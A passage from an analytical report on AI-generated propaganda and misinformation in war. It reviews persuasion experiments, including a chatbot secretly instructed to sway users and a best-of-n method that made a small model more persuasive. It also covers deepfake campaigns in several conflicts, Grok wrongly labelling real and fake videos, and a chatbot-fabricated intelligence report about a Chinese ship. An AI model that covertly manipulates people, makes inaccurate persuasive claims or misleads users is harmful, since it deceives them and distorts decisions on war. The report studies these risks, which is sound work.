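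A later test outside the laboratory came from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It helped spread more than a dozen false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. According to one, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story.

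In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site had published and found an abrupt change on 20 September 2023. Until then, its operators had copied articles word for word, mostly from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. Afterwards, they used AI to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They failed to delete some of the model's notes from the published articles, which revealed the use of AI. One note described the article's tone as cynical towards the US government and NATO. Others contained importance scores for source articles, presumably to help the operators choose what to publish.

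The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. To avoid exaggerating the increase, Wack and colleagues used a busy period before AI as the baseline rather than the two quiet months just before the change. The range of topics also widened. Their statistical measure of variety within articles rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and the site paid more attention to crime, guns and international news. Other things may have changed at the same time, and nobody outside the operation knows what it cost to run.

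Rewriting stories with AI let the operators slant material from mainstream outlets or Russian-language sources as they wanted. It also produced text that a search engine would not immediately match to the original. Saving money on writers was probably not the main attraction, since copying and pasting was already very cheap. Wack and his colleagues think the flow of ordinary news served mainly to make the site look real when it published an invention such as the story about the yachts.

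To see whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles, written by professionals at partisan outlets, were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

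AI let DC Weekly publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, with no visible loss of persuasiveness. Whether the extra articles had any effect depends on how many people read them, which output figures don't measure.

### AI video

People often assume that a realistic video will inflame the public more than any text could, and *Let's Get Reel* (2026) started from a similar assumption. International relations researchers often use short written scenarios to measure opinion on foreign policy, and the paper examines whether AI-generated video would work better.

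A preregistered survey experiment compared four ways of presenting material: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a similar text without images, and a short written summary. The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effects, but it produced neither the strongest emotional reactions nor the largest shifts in policy preferences. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions outperformed the short summary on every measure except attentiveness.

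This counts against video having a special power over opinions about foreign policy. It also fits the Russian pre-war experiment, in which a few sentences about missiles were enough to greatly increase support for force. Length and detail seem to have mattered more than the medium.

But the experiment tested video as a way of telling a story, whereas a deepfake is meant to serve as proof. People who doubt a written report that soldiers have massacred villagers may believe apparent footage of it. The experiment could not measure that difference if respondents accepted the scenario in every format. It also did not test how people behave on their phones, where a video may hold the attention of those who would never read a long text. The result is a good reason to doubt that AI video is more moving than writing, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI video is more believable or more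 likely to find an audience.

### Conversation with a chatbot

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of this difference. Tens of thousands of British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

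A 200-word message from one of OpenAI's newer models moved opinion by roughly 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. Depending on the model, conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message did. This is the strongest evidence that conversation is more persuasive than written propaganda.

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The approaches that produced the most checkable claims also tended to be the most persuasive. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, and telling the model to use moral appeals tuned to the participant's values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

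Many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who were initially opposed. Nearly 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Yet when they told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A chatbot arguing for war might therefore persuade people with true but one-sided facts, which would leave a fact-checker little to correct.

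A propagandist also does not need one of the leading models. The researchers had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, then picked the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

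Other studies have also found large effects. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the Washington think tank AEI, describes an experiment published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants before the 2024 US election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

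AI also beats most human persuaders at this task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that ordinary people shifted a stranger's views on British policy by 4.7 points, and the AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. The most persuasive members of the public, selected beforehand in a three-week tournament, managed 7.2 points, which was 5.6 fewer than the AI.

Of these studies, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) comes closest to a question about war. In December 2024, Walter asked 811 Americans how far the next administration should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale from ending all support to doing whatever it took to help Ukraine win. Some then spent up to six minutes talking with a version of ChatGPT that tried to move them towards the middle option, keeping support at its current level. These conversations reduced polarisation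 by about 20 percentage points on his measure, and the effect was still detectable a month later in a follow-up survey disguised as an unrelated study.

The result shows that a short conversation can change opinions about a real war, including those of people who want their country to do more. The true change may be smaller than the measured one. Walter told the comparison chatbot to make people feel more confident in their existing views, so part of the gap could come from that chatbot strengthening those views. Respondents were also considering aid to another country's army, not whether to send their own.

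In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter found that the chatbot, paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments each reduced polarisation by about 10 points, so conversation had no advantage over the list. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) also reports research in which customised messages and extended conversations did no better than one basic argument.

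These findings seem to contradict the British study, but they can plausibly be reconciled. Walter gave the chatbot, the humans and the readers the same set of arguments, so the chatbot had less opportunity to win by knowing more. If AI persuades mainly by producing relevant facts faster than a person can, giving everyone the same facts should remove most of its advantage.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o, which they introduced as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. People felt less personal trust in the supposedly Chinese chatbot beforehand, but it persuaded them just as well as the supposedly American one. Exposing a chatbot as foreign may therefore protect its audience less than governments hope.

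### From a changed opinion to a war

In almost all these experiments, the researchers paid people to read or discuss the material, but a propagandist has to find willing listeners. To measure how much this matters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

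After participants had used a chatbot normally for a month, researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum, the secret instructions would produce a shift of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

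The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it did so in passing, which was less persuasive than a proper argument. Participants were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

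The chatbot would have had even fewer openings to discuss war, since the conflict with Iran came up in 0.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 1.8 per cent for economic problems. People would presumably ask far more about a war that threatened them directly, so the figure could rise sharply in a crisis. But Velez and colleagues were imitating a company that controls a popular chatbot. A foreign agency with a few hundred fake accounts would find it harder to start conversations.

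Persuasion also fades. In the British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4. A slow campaign to prepare a public for war would therefore have to keep repeating its messages, but this fading offers little protection in a crisis that lasts a few days.

Rival messages weaken the effect further. Most of the experiments let people hear only one side, but in a real crisis they would hear competing claims from governments, opposition parties and the press. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more in many cases, whichever side they argued for. If both sides in a debate over war used chatbots, much of the effect would presumably cancel out. The danger is greater where a government can instruct the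 country's chatbots and block foreign ones.

Existing beliefs are a less reliable defence. Liu and colleagues found that people changed their views more slowly on political topics, and that those with an inflated and easily wounded pride in their nation were harder to persuade, whatever the chatbot's nationality. Velez and his colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. In Britain, though, people who initially disagreed changed their views more than average, perhaps because they had more room to shift. Voters might also lack firm opinions about a sudden crisis over a country they know little about, which would make them easier to persuade on it than on a subject like abortion.

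Accepting a claim is also very different from wanting to fight. Goldstein and his colleagues measured whether people believed, for example, that the United States had fabricated reports of Syrian chemical attacks to justify a strike, or that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. An American who believes these things has less reason to support military action. DC Weekly's stories about Ukrainian corruption similarly gave readers a reason to oppose sending aid. The British study covered foreign policy and defence, but its main results average them with subjects such as housing and health care.

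However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on both people's opinions and their behaviour, such as signing petitions. Petitions are closer than survey answers to the kind of pressure that politicians notice. But signing one takes a minute and puts nobody at risk, while supporting a war may seriously harm the supporter and their children.

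A campaign's effect on national opinion depends heavily on its reach. Suppose a campaign draws 5 per cent of adults into conversations that raise their support for a military strike by 10 percentage points. National support rises by half a point, and a month later perhaps a fifth of a point remains. To match the 8 points that Putin's statement added to the reported missile threat in the Russian experiment, the campaign would have to reach 80 per cent of adults. Presidents and national broadcasters can reach that many people, but covert networks of fake accounts almost never can unless a prominent politician repeats their story, as members of Congress did with the yachts.

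## AI-generated content in recent wars

War gives covert propagandists an audience they usually struggle to find, because people search for footage that journalists cannot yet supply. A fabricated video can reach them before the real pictures do. Since 2022, AI content in wartime has grown from a few crude videos of presidents into a routine part of social media. It still seems to be a minority of the false material, and the evidence so far does not establish that it has changed how many people support a war.

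### Ukraine and Gaza

In mid-March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into a Ukrainian news website and posted a deepfake in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to surrender. A similar message ran on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. The hack made the fake appear to come from a trusted source. But the video was poorly made, the Ukrainian government had warned people before the invasion to expect something like it, and Zelensky himself quickly exposed it. News reports blamed Russia, though no significant evidence of its involvement had emerged by the following year.

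*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching et al., 2023) examines how Twitter users talked about deepfakes during the first seven months of 2022. Of 4,869 tweets that mentioned deepfakes together with Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine, it analyses the 1,231 that contained a usable comment in English, German or French. In 60 tweets, users called real media fake, while only 11 correctly identified a deepfake. Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which a recording glitch made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users took the glitch as proof that he was gravely ill or in hiding.

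The researchers searched for the word "deepfake", so they found people who were already thinking about fakes. Their figures don't show how common such suspicion was among the wider public. The researchers also left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian, so their results don't show how the surrender video affected the people it was meant for.

Anybody could use an image generator when the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, but AI content made up only a small fraction of the misleading material that circulated in the war's early days, according to the Washington think tank Brookings. *Deep Fake in Swords of Iron*, published that November by the Israeli security institute INSS, reported that some researchers considered the spread of deepfakes unprecedented. Both could be true, since a record number of deepfakes might still be a small share of all misleading material. INSS also cited a CBS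 News executive who said that only 10 per cent of more than 1,000 videos sent to the network's news desk were genuine, but that figure doesn't separate AI fakes from old footage with a false caption.

Detection software can also create falsehoods, as it did in the same war. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, posted a photograph of an infant whom Hamas had burned to death. A detection tool called AI or Not classified it as AI-generated, and a wave of accusations against Israel followed. The company later said that the photograph was real, but by then people who denied the massacre had what looked like technical evidence.

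### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, and the two countries then fought for nearly 100 hours.

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 social media posts about the conflict between India and Pakistan for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*. Recycled footage was the most common form of misinformation from both countries. Indian users and television channels presented footage of the bombing of Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan, and a picture of a plane crash in Philadelphia circulated as proof that India's navy had destroyed the port of Karachi. Clips from video games also drew millions of views.

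Some of the most popular fakes were AI-generated. An image of a Rawalpindi stadium in ruins got 9.6 million views on X and still had no correction attached when Khan and her colleagues published. In another, a Pakistani general seemed to admit losing two fighter jets. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that it was an altered recording of a 2024 press conference, New India Abroad reported.

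Khan and colleagues argue that disinformation contributed to the escalation and helped manufacture support for all-out war. But they studied what people posted and did not measure its effect on opinion or policy. The timing also weakens their claim, because the surge they tracked followed India's first strikes and so cannot explain why India attacked. The fighting then stopped within days, while new falsehoods were still appearing. On 12 May, for example, several large Indian accounts posted almost identical claims about a radiation leak in Pakistan.

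Much of the AI content portrayed each audience's own side as winning. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* quotes an assessment that Indian fakes served to manufacture a sense of triumph. People who think their army has already humiliated the enemy may be content to stop. They may also overestimate their chances and see no reason to compromise, which is the error that closes the bargaining range in Fearon's model.

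Observers can also blame AI for fakes made without it. In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, accused China of using fake accounts to spread AI images of debris from jets that Chinese weapons had destroyed, to damage sales of the French Rafale fighter, as NDTV reported. Its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) replaced this claim with one that China had spread mislabelled photographs and video game clips to promote its own J-10.

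### Counting AI content in the wars on Iran

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) called the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 the first AI war. *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites EDMO for the claim that people created more of the misinformation with generative AI than by traditional methods. The Israeli Internet Association reached a very different result when it studied 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations in 23 countries. The Jerusalem Post reports that more than 70 per cent of the false content was real material taken out of context, while AI tools had produced about a fifth. This study is better evidence than the label "first AI war", although it covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine and doesn't show which fakes had the largest audiences.

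Iran was also a target of AI propaganda in that war. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes an AI-assisted network of X accounts that promoted the overthrow of the Iranian government in posts timed to match Israel's air strikes on Evin Prison in Tehran.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, false footage of explosions in Tel Aviv and burning American warships appeared almost immediately. Brookings used data from Community Notes, which volunteers on X write to add context to misleading posts, to estimate how much of the disputed material involved AI. X shows a note only if raters with differing viewpoints agree that it is helpful, but it releases data on every note. The analysis counted notes containing terms such as "deepfake", "AI-generated" or the name of an AI model.

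Volunteers wrote more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI in the first weeks of the war, the highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. Around the 2024 US election, 1.5 per cent of all notes mentioned AI. By early 2026 the share was 7 to 8 per cent.

A note records a volunteer's opinion and does not prove that anyone used AI. Volunteers often have no reliable way to test a video, and some may call real footage AI-generated because they dislike what it shows. The total would also include notes written to defend a video as genuine if they mentioned AI. The search terms included "bot" and "palm" (PaLM was a Google language model), so complaints about automated accounts, or even references to palm trees, could have inflated the total. The increase had begun before the war, with surges after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence linked to immigration enforcement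 in Minnesota. The data are good evidence that arguments about AI have become common on X, although even at the peak more than nine in ten notes did not mention it.

### Campaigns traced to Iran

Iran's embassies and state media distributed some of the AI content openly. A body linked to the Iranian state produced animations of Donald Trump and Netanyahu as Lego figures, and state television broadcast several of them. On 15 April the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan posted a video of Jesus punching Trump into hell, which got more than 17 million views within a day (Alpert, 2026, *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*). Alpert, a former Biden administration official, argues that these obviously fictional cartoons work by giving people who already dislike the war something to enjoy and share.

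Other material was meant to deceive. The *Tehran Times* published a satellite image that seemed to show damage to an American radar base in Qatar. According to The Cipher Brief, BBC Verify found that it was a real image of a different place, altered with Google's AI tools.

The best-attributed covert network contained at least 62 accounts, which the Clemson University Media Forensics Hub (2026) linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The operators posed as people from places such as Texas, Chile and Scotland, and spent months building a following with posts about local politics. After the war started, they switched to footage of Iranian strikes, a Clemson analyst told Euronews (2026). PolitiFact reports that people set up such accounts by hand.

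Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* describes a campaign in which AI was more central. Cyabra, a company that tracks influence campaigns, counted more than 145 million views in under two weeks, nearly three-quarters of them on TikTok. The first videos showed invented Iranian victories, and some captions still contained what appeared to be prompts for the AI model. Later videos showed American military funerals, desperate soldiers and children grieving for a parent. Dozens of accounts posted versions of the children's videos with identical dialogue. Cyabra infers central direction from this repetition and from bursts of more than 1,000 posts within an hour, but this is weaker evidence of who ran the campaign than Clemson's attribution of particular accounts. The fake accounts in Cyabra's first investigation reached about 18 million potential views, far fewer than the 145 million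 counted across the campaign.

*How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, describes two networks of about 20 X accounts each. Together, their posts about the war got more than a billion views in its first month, a total that includes posts made without AI. The larger network's most popular post simply named countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The same network's AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv got more than 11 million views despite being labelled as AI-generated. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared the larger network's posts, but ISD found no other sign of state backing and could not tell whether the operators wanted influence or money.

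### Payment for viral posts, and AI content from the American side

X shares revenue with users whose posts attract a large audience. To qualify, they must buy a Premium subscription, have at least 500 Premium followers and reach about five million impressions in three months, ThePrint reports. X's head of product said that about 99 per cent of the accounts sharing AI-generated war footage were trying to exploit these payments. The company has an interest in blaming fraudsters instead of foreign governments, but some independent evidence fits his claim. In a sample by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, every account that received a Community Note for misleading war footage had the paid blue tick.

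The sums are small. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, cites an estimate of $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users. At the higher rate, the larger of the two networks ISD described would have earned at most about $9,300 for its 772 million views, or roughly $400 for each of its 23 accounts, if every view had come from a verified user. That is poor pay for a professional propagandist but could be worthwhile for someone in a low-wage country who can produce a video in minutes.

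In early March, X announced that it would stop paying users for 90 days if they posted AI videos of armed conflict without a label, though it would still let them share the videos, according to 404 Media. AI fakes continued to spread, AFP found in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, a story carried by Arab News. One user with a paid account ignored a direct request from X's head of product to label a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames. The video got more than two million views.

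Some of the content that looked sympathetic to the American government was also made for money. In one video, a soldier said she was standing her ground to help "make America great again", then asked viewers to follow her account. PolitiFact found that she did not exist. At least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube posted mainly AI videos of this kind, and they had more than 174,000 followers combined.

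The White House made its own online videos promoting the war on Iran. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* calls such content AI-generated, but the videos it describes combine real strike footage with clips from games, films and American football, which an editor could assemble without AI. The figure of two billion impressions is the White House's own count. Trump has used AI imagery elsewhere, including a video of Gaza rebuilt as a resort with a golden statue of himself, but the evidence that his government relied on AI to promote the war is much weaker than the headline suggests.

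### The liar's dividend

People who know that convincing fakes exist may doubt authentic footage too. Someone caught on a genuine recording can therefore dismiss it as a fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials, where a commander confronted with a recording of an unlawful order could benefit from claiming that someone had cloned his voice, even if he did not convince the judges.

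During the war on Iran, false rumours spread that Netanyahu had died in an Iranian strike. Brookings reports that X's chatbot, Grok, made the rumours worse by wrongly telling users that videos of him were deepfakes. Grok also told users that AI-generated scenes from the war were real. Someone who asked it whether a video was real could therefore become more confident in a false belief.

Some people also fabricated technical evidence. The Cipher Brief describes a case in which they used "heatmaps" to claim that professional photographs of a bombed site in Tehran were AI-generated. Forensic experts found the heatmaps meaningless. A supposed research institute then published a similar analysis of a screenshot of an Instagram post showing a *New York Times* photograph, and its false conclusion got more than 600,000 views. The article argues that Iran spreads obvious fakes to make people doubt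 genuine evidence. It offers little direct evidence of that intention, and large numbers of fakes made for money would create the same doubt.

Politicians can gain support by denying a true story. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. The denial either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. Two of these four experiments compared people who read about the incident with people who watched the video. The table gives the increase in support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations.

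| False denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44 per cent of those who read about the incident and saw no response said they would not support the politician. A false denial cut this to between 32 and 34 per cent, and in a separate experiment it worked better than an apology. But it did not consistently make people disbelieve the story or generally reduce their trust in the media. Perhaps some participants cared more about having a reason to forgive the politician than about knowing what had happened.

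Denials mostly failed when the evidence was on video, but Schiff and colleagues finished collecting their data in November 2022, before most people had seen a realistic AI video. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent between the two experiments, and the one successful denial of a video came in the second. The researchers also note that the second experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger. Researchers would need to repeat the test now to find out whether denials of video evidence still fail as often.

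A domestic scandal also differs from a crisis between states. If a government dismisses genuine footage of its own soldiers killing civilians, its supporters may feel less pressure to stop the war, while the victims' country becomes angrier at the denial. The liar's dividend could also hurt an honest government. Suppose a state shoots down a civilian aircraft by mistake and releases a real recording to prove it. The other side's public may reject the recording, even though it is the best evidence that nobody intended an attack.

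### Whether AI content changed support for the war

In the polls that Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed, American support for the war on Iran was low from the start and fell further. Blavity reports an Ipsos poll in which 58 per cent opposed the strikes and 78 per cent opposed sending ground troops.

The fall in support coincided with the pro-Iran campaigns, but also with events that could each have turned people against the war without any deepfakes. Thirteen American service members had died by mid-April, disruption in the Strait of Hormuz threatened to raise energy prices, and a US strike had killed many children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Most Americans also opposed the war before the campaigns had been running for long, so pro-Iran accounts were often telling people what they already thought.

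None of the research on these campaigns shows that AI content changed support for the war. Brookings counted notes, while Cyabra and ISD counted views and shares. To detect an effect, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they encountered the material, or show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their opinions with those of people who had not seen it.

*Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspicious accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The researchers chose the accounts because their behaviour resembled earlier Iranian operations, but do not claim to have proved that Iran ran them. Posts that stirred up divisions over the war, for instance by calling it a distraction from the Epstein files, got about 41 per cent more reposts than posts on other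 subjects. Those that boasted of Iran's military strength got about 35 per cent fewer.

This is useful evidence of what Bluesky users like to share, but not of whether the posts changed anyone's mind, because people who already opposed the war were presumably the most likely to repost criticism of it. The audience was also small. An estimated 293,666 users saw the divisive posts, or about one in 900 American adults even if all of them lived in the United States.

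This propaganda had a different purpose from the kind that leads a country into war. QOSHE's *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Policy* article, argues that Iran wanted to raise morale at home, win sympathy abroad and make Americans and Israelis tired of fighting. Iran could hope to outlast the patience of enemies whose armed forces it could not match. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Clemson hub, said that eroding support for Trump and Netanyahu might shorten the war. In the bargaining model, a leader whose voters will punish him for continuing to fight should accept a worse settlement.

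The same material could also prolong a war. An Iranian who believes that missiles have flattened Tel Aviv has less reason to accept a compromise, and an American who sees fake footage of captured soldiers may want revenge. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) reports that the two sides had signed only a memorandum of understanding by June. There is no good way to tell whether propaganda brought even that agreement closer.

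Propagandists also tried to prevent the war. According to CSIS, three days before the first American strikes, the research company Graphika detected a coordinated campaign that exaggerated Iran's military capabilities and warned how much a war would cost. The United States and Israel still attacked. Propaganda against fighting does not necessarily lead to a just peace. If Ukrainian soldiers had believed the Zelensky deepfake in 2022, the war might have ended sooner but on Russia's terms.

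## How false information misleads leaders and intelligence analysts

A propagandist who wants to push a country into war has to reach millions of people to do it through voters, but may need to deceive only one analyst or minister to do it through the government. That person has to believe the falsehood only until somebody gives an order. False information can also mislead governments without anyone intending it. According to CNN, an AI chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war on Iran.

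### From the source to the commander

Military intelligence starts with raw material such as an intercepted phone call, a satellite photograph or a ship's cargo list. An analyst works out what the material means and writes a report. Staff officers use the report to plan an operation, and a commander approves the plan or asks a political leader to do so. Most of these people never see the raw material, so they rely on someone earlier in the chain to have checked it.

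| Stage | How a false item gets through | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone forges a document, a sensor malfunctions, or a genuine record is ambiguous | Finding the original and establishing who produced it |
| Analyst | The analyst trusts a summary, or sees what they expected to see | Rereading the raw material and looking for evidence from an unrelated source |
| Report | The standard format hides how weak the evidence is | A second analyst's review, and a note of where each claim came from |
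| Commander | The report looks routine and time is short | Asking for the underlying evidence before acting |
| Political leader | The report confirms what the leader already thinks | Contacting the other government, or waiting |

An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball got a false story through most of these stages before the invasion of Iraq. Colin Powell's drawings of mobile weapons laboratories relied heavily on his account. Curveball had told his story to German intelligence, and American analysts worked from German reports without being able to question him properly. Some CIA officers doubted him, but Powell did not hear of their doubts before he presented the drawings. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

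When an AI tool searches for something rare, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose an intelligence service screens 10,000 ships, of which 100 are carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An AI tool correctly flags 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 ships. Only 90 of the 585 flagged ships, or about 15 per cent, are carrying the parts. If a separate check with the same error rates examines all the flagged ships, it will flag 81 that are carrying the parts and about 25 that are not. A ship flagged by both checks therefore has about a 77 per cent chance of carrying the parts.

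The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. If someone just asks an AI tool to rewrite its first answer as a formal report, the report will always agree with that answer, and the chance that the ship is guilty will remain 15 per cent. A commander who reads the report may still assume that a trained person examined the evidence.

### The Chinese ship

Something very similar seems to have happened in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed on CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

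The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other finished intelligence.

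American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft had taken off. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the boarding.

This account depends on anonymous sources, not all of whom described every part of it. CNN, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the plan to intercept the ship to four people. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said aircraft were in the air. The most alarming statement, that the report "almost started a war", came from one person, who also called the report "entirely false".

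CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in the Chinese state-run *Global Times* article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

Within days, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter relied on public reporting and described the error only as a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. The episode is credible because several sources agree on the main points, but the letter does not confirm it, and no official body has publicly done so.

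Accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, but in CNN's own text the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error. The difference affects which safeguards failed. In CNN's account, neither the analyst nor anyone who handled the report while it circulated stopped it, and officials found the error only when they asked for the evidence just before the operation.

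CNN's reporting gives no sign that China, Iran or anyone else planted the false information, so this error is weak evidence that hostile states can fool American intelligence with AI. But a chatbot that draws on public information is an obvious target for deception. In June 2021, false tracking data placed a British and a Dutch warship close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Someone who wanted two countries to fight could plant similar records where an AI tool would find them, without needing to deceive a journalist or a voter.

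### How close the ship came to causing a war

American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, long before generative AI existed. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, and the US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. The American government refused to apologise, which caused lasting resentment in China, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

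China also seems to have tolerated a more forceful operation in November 2025. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related cargo on its way from China to Iran. No armed confrontation with China followed.

These precedents suggest that "almost started a war" is an exaggeration. But the *Yinhe*'s crew did not face an armed boarding at sea, and in 2026 the United States was already fighting in the region. If American troops had killed Chinese sailors, Beijing would have known that the accusation was false and might have taken it for a pretext. Washington would have had little reason to believe a Chinese denial, because China would have denied the charge even if it were true. This is the private-information problem in Fearon's model, and the false report would have created it. Even so, the incident would have become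 a war only if Chinese leaders had chosen a military response and American leaders had answered it.

The checks failed completely before the missile strike on the school in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children at the start of the same war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* account reporting that investigators found an intelligence analyst had written a note identifying the building as a school. The people choosing targets missed the note, partly because military computer systems did not share information.

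Sources disagree about how far AI was responsible. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed humans. Both explanations may be partly right, since a targeting system that uses an old database will reproduce any errors people have left in it. The war had already begun, so the strike could not have caused it, but it shows that a military can have the correct information and still act on the wrong information.

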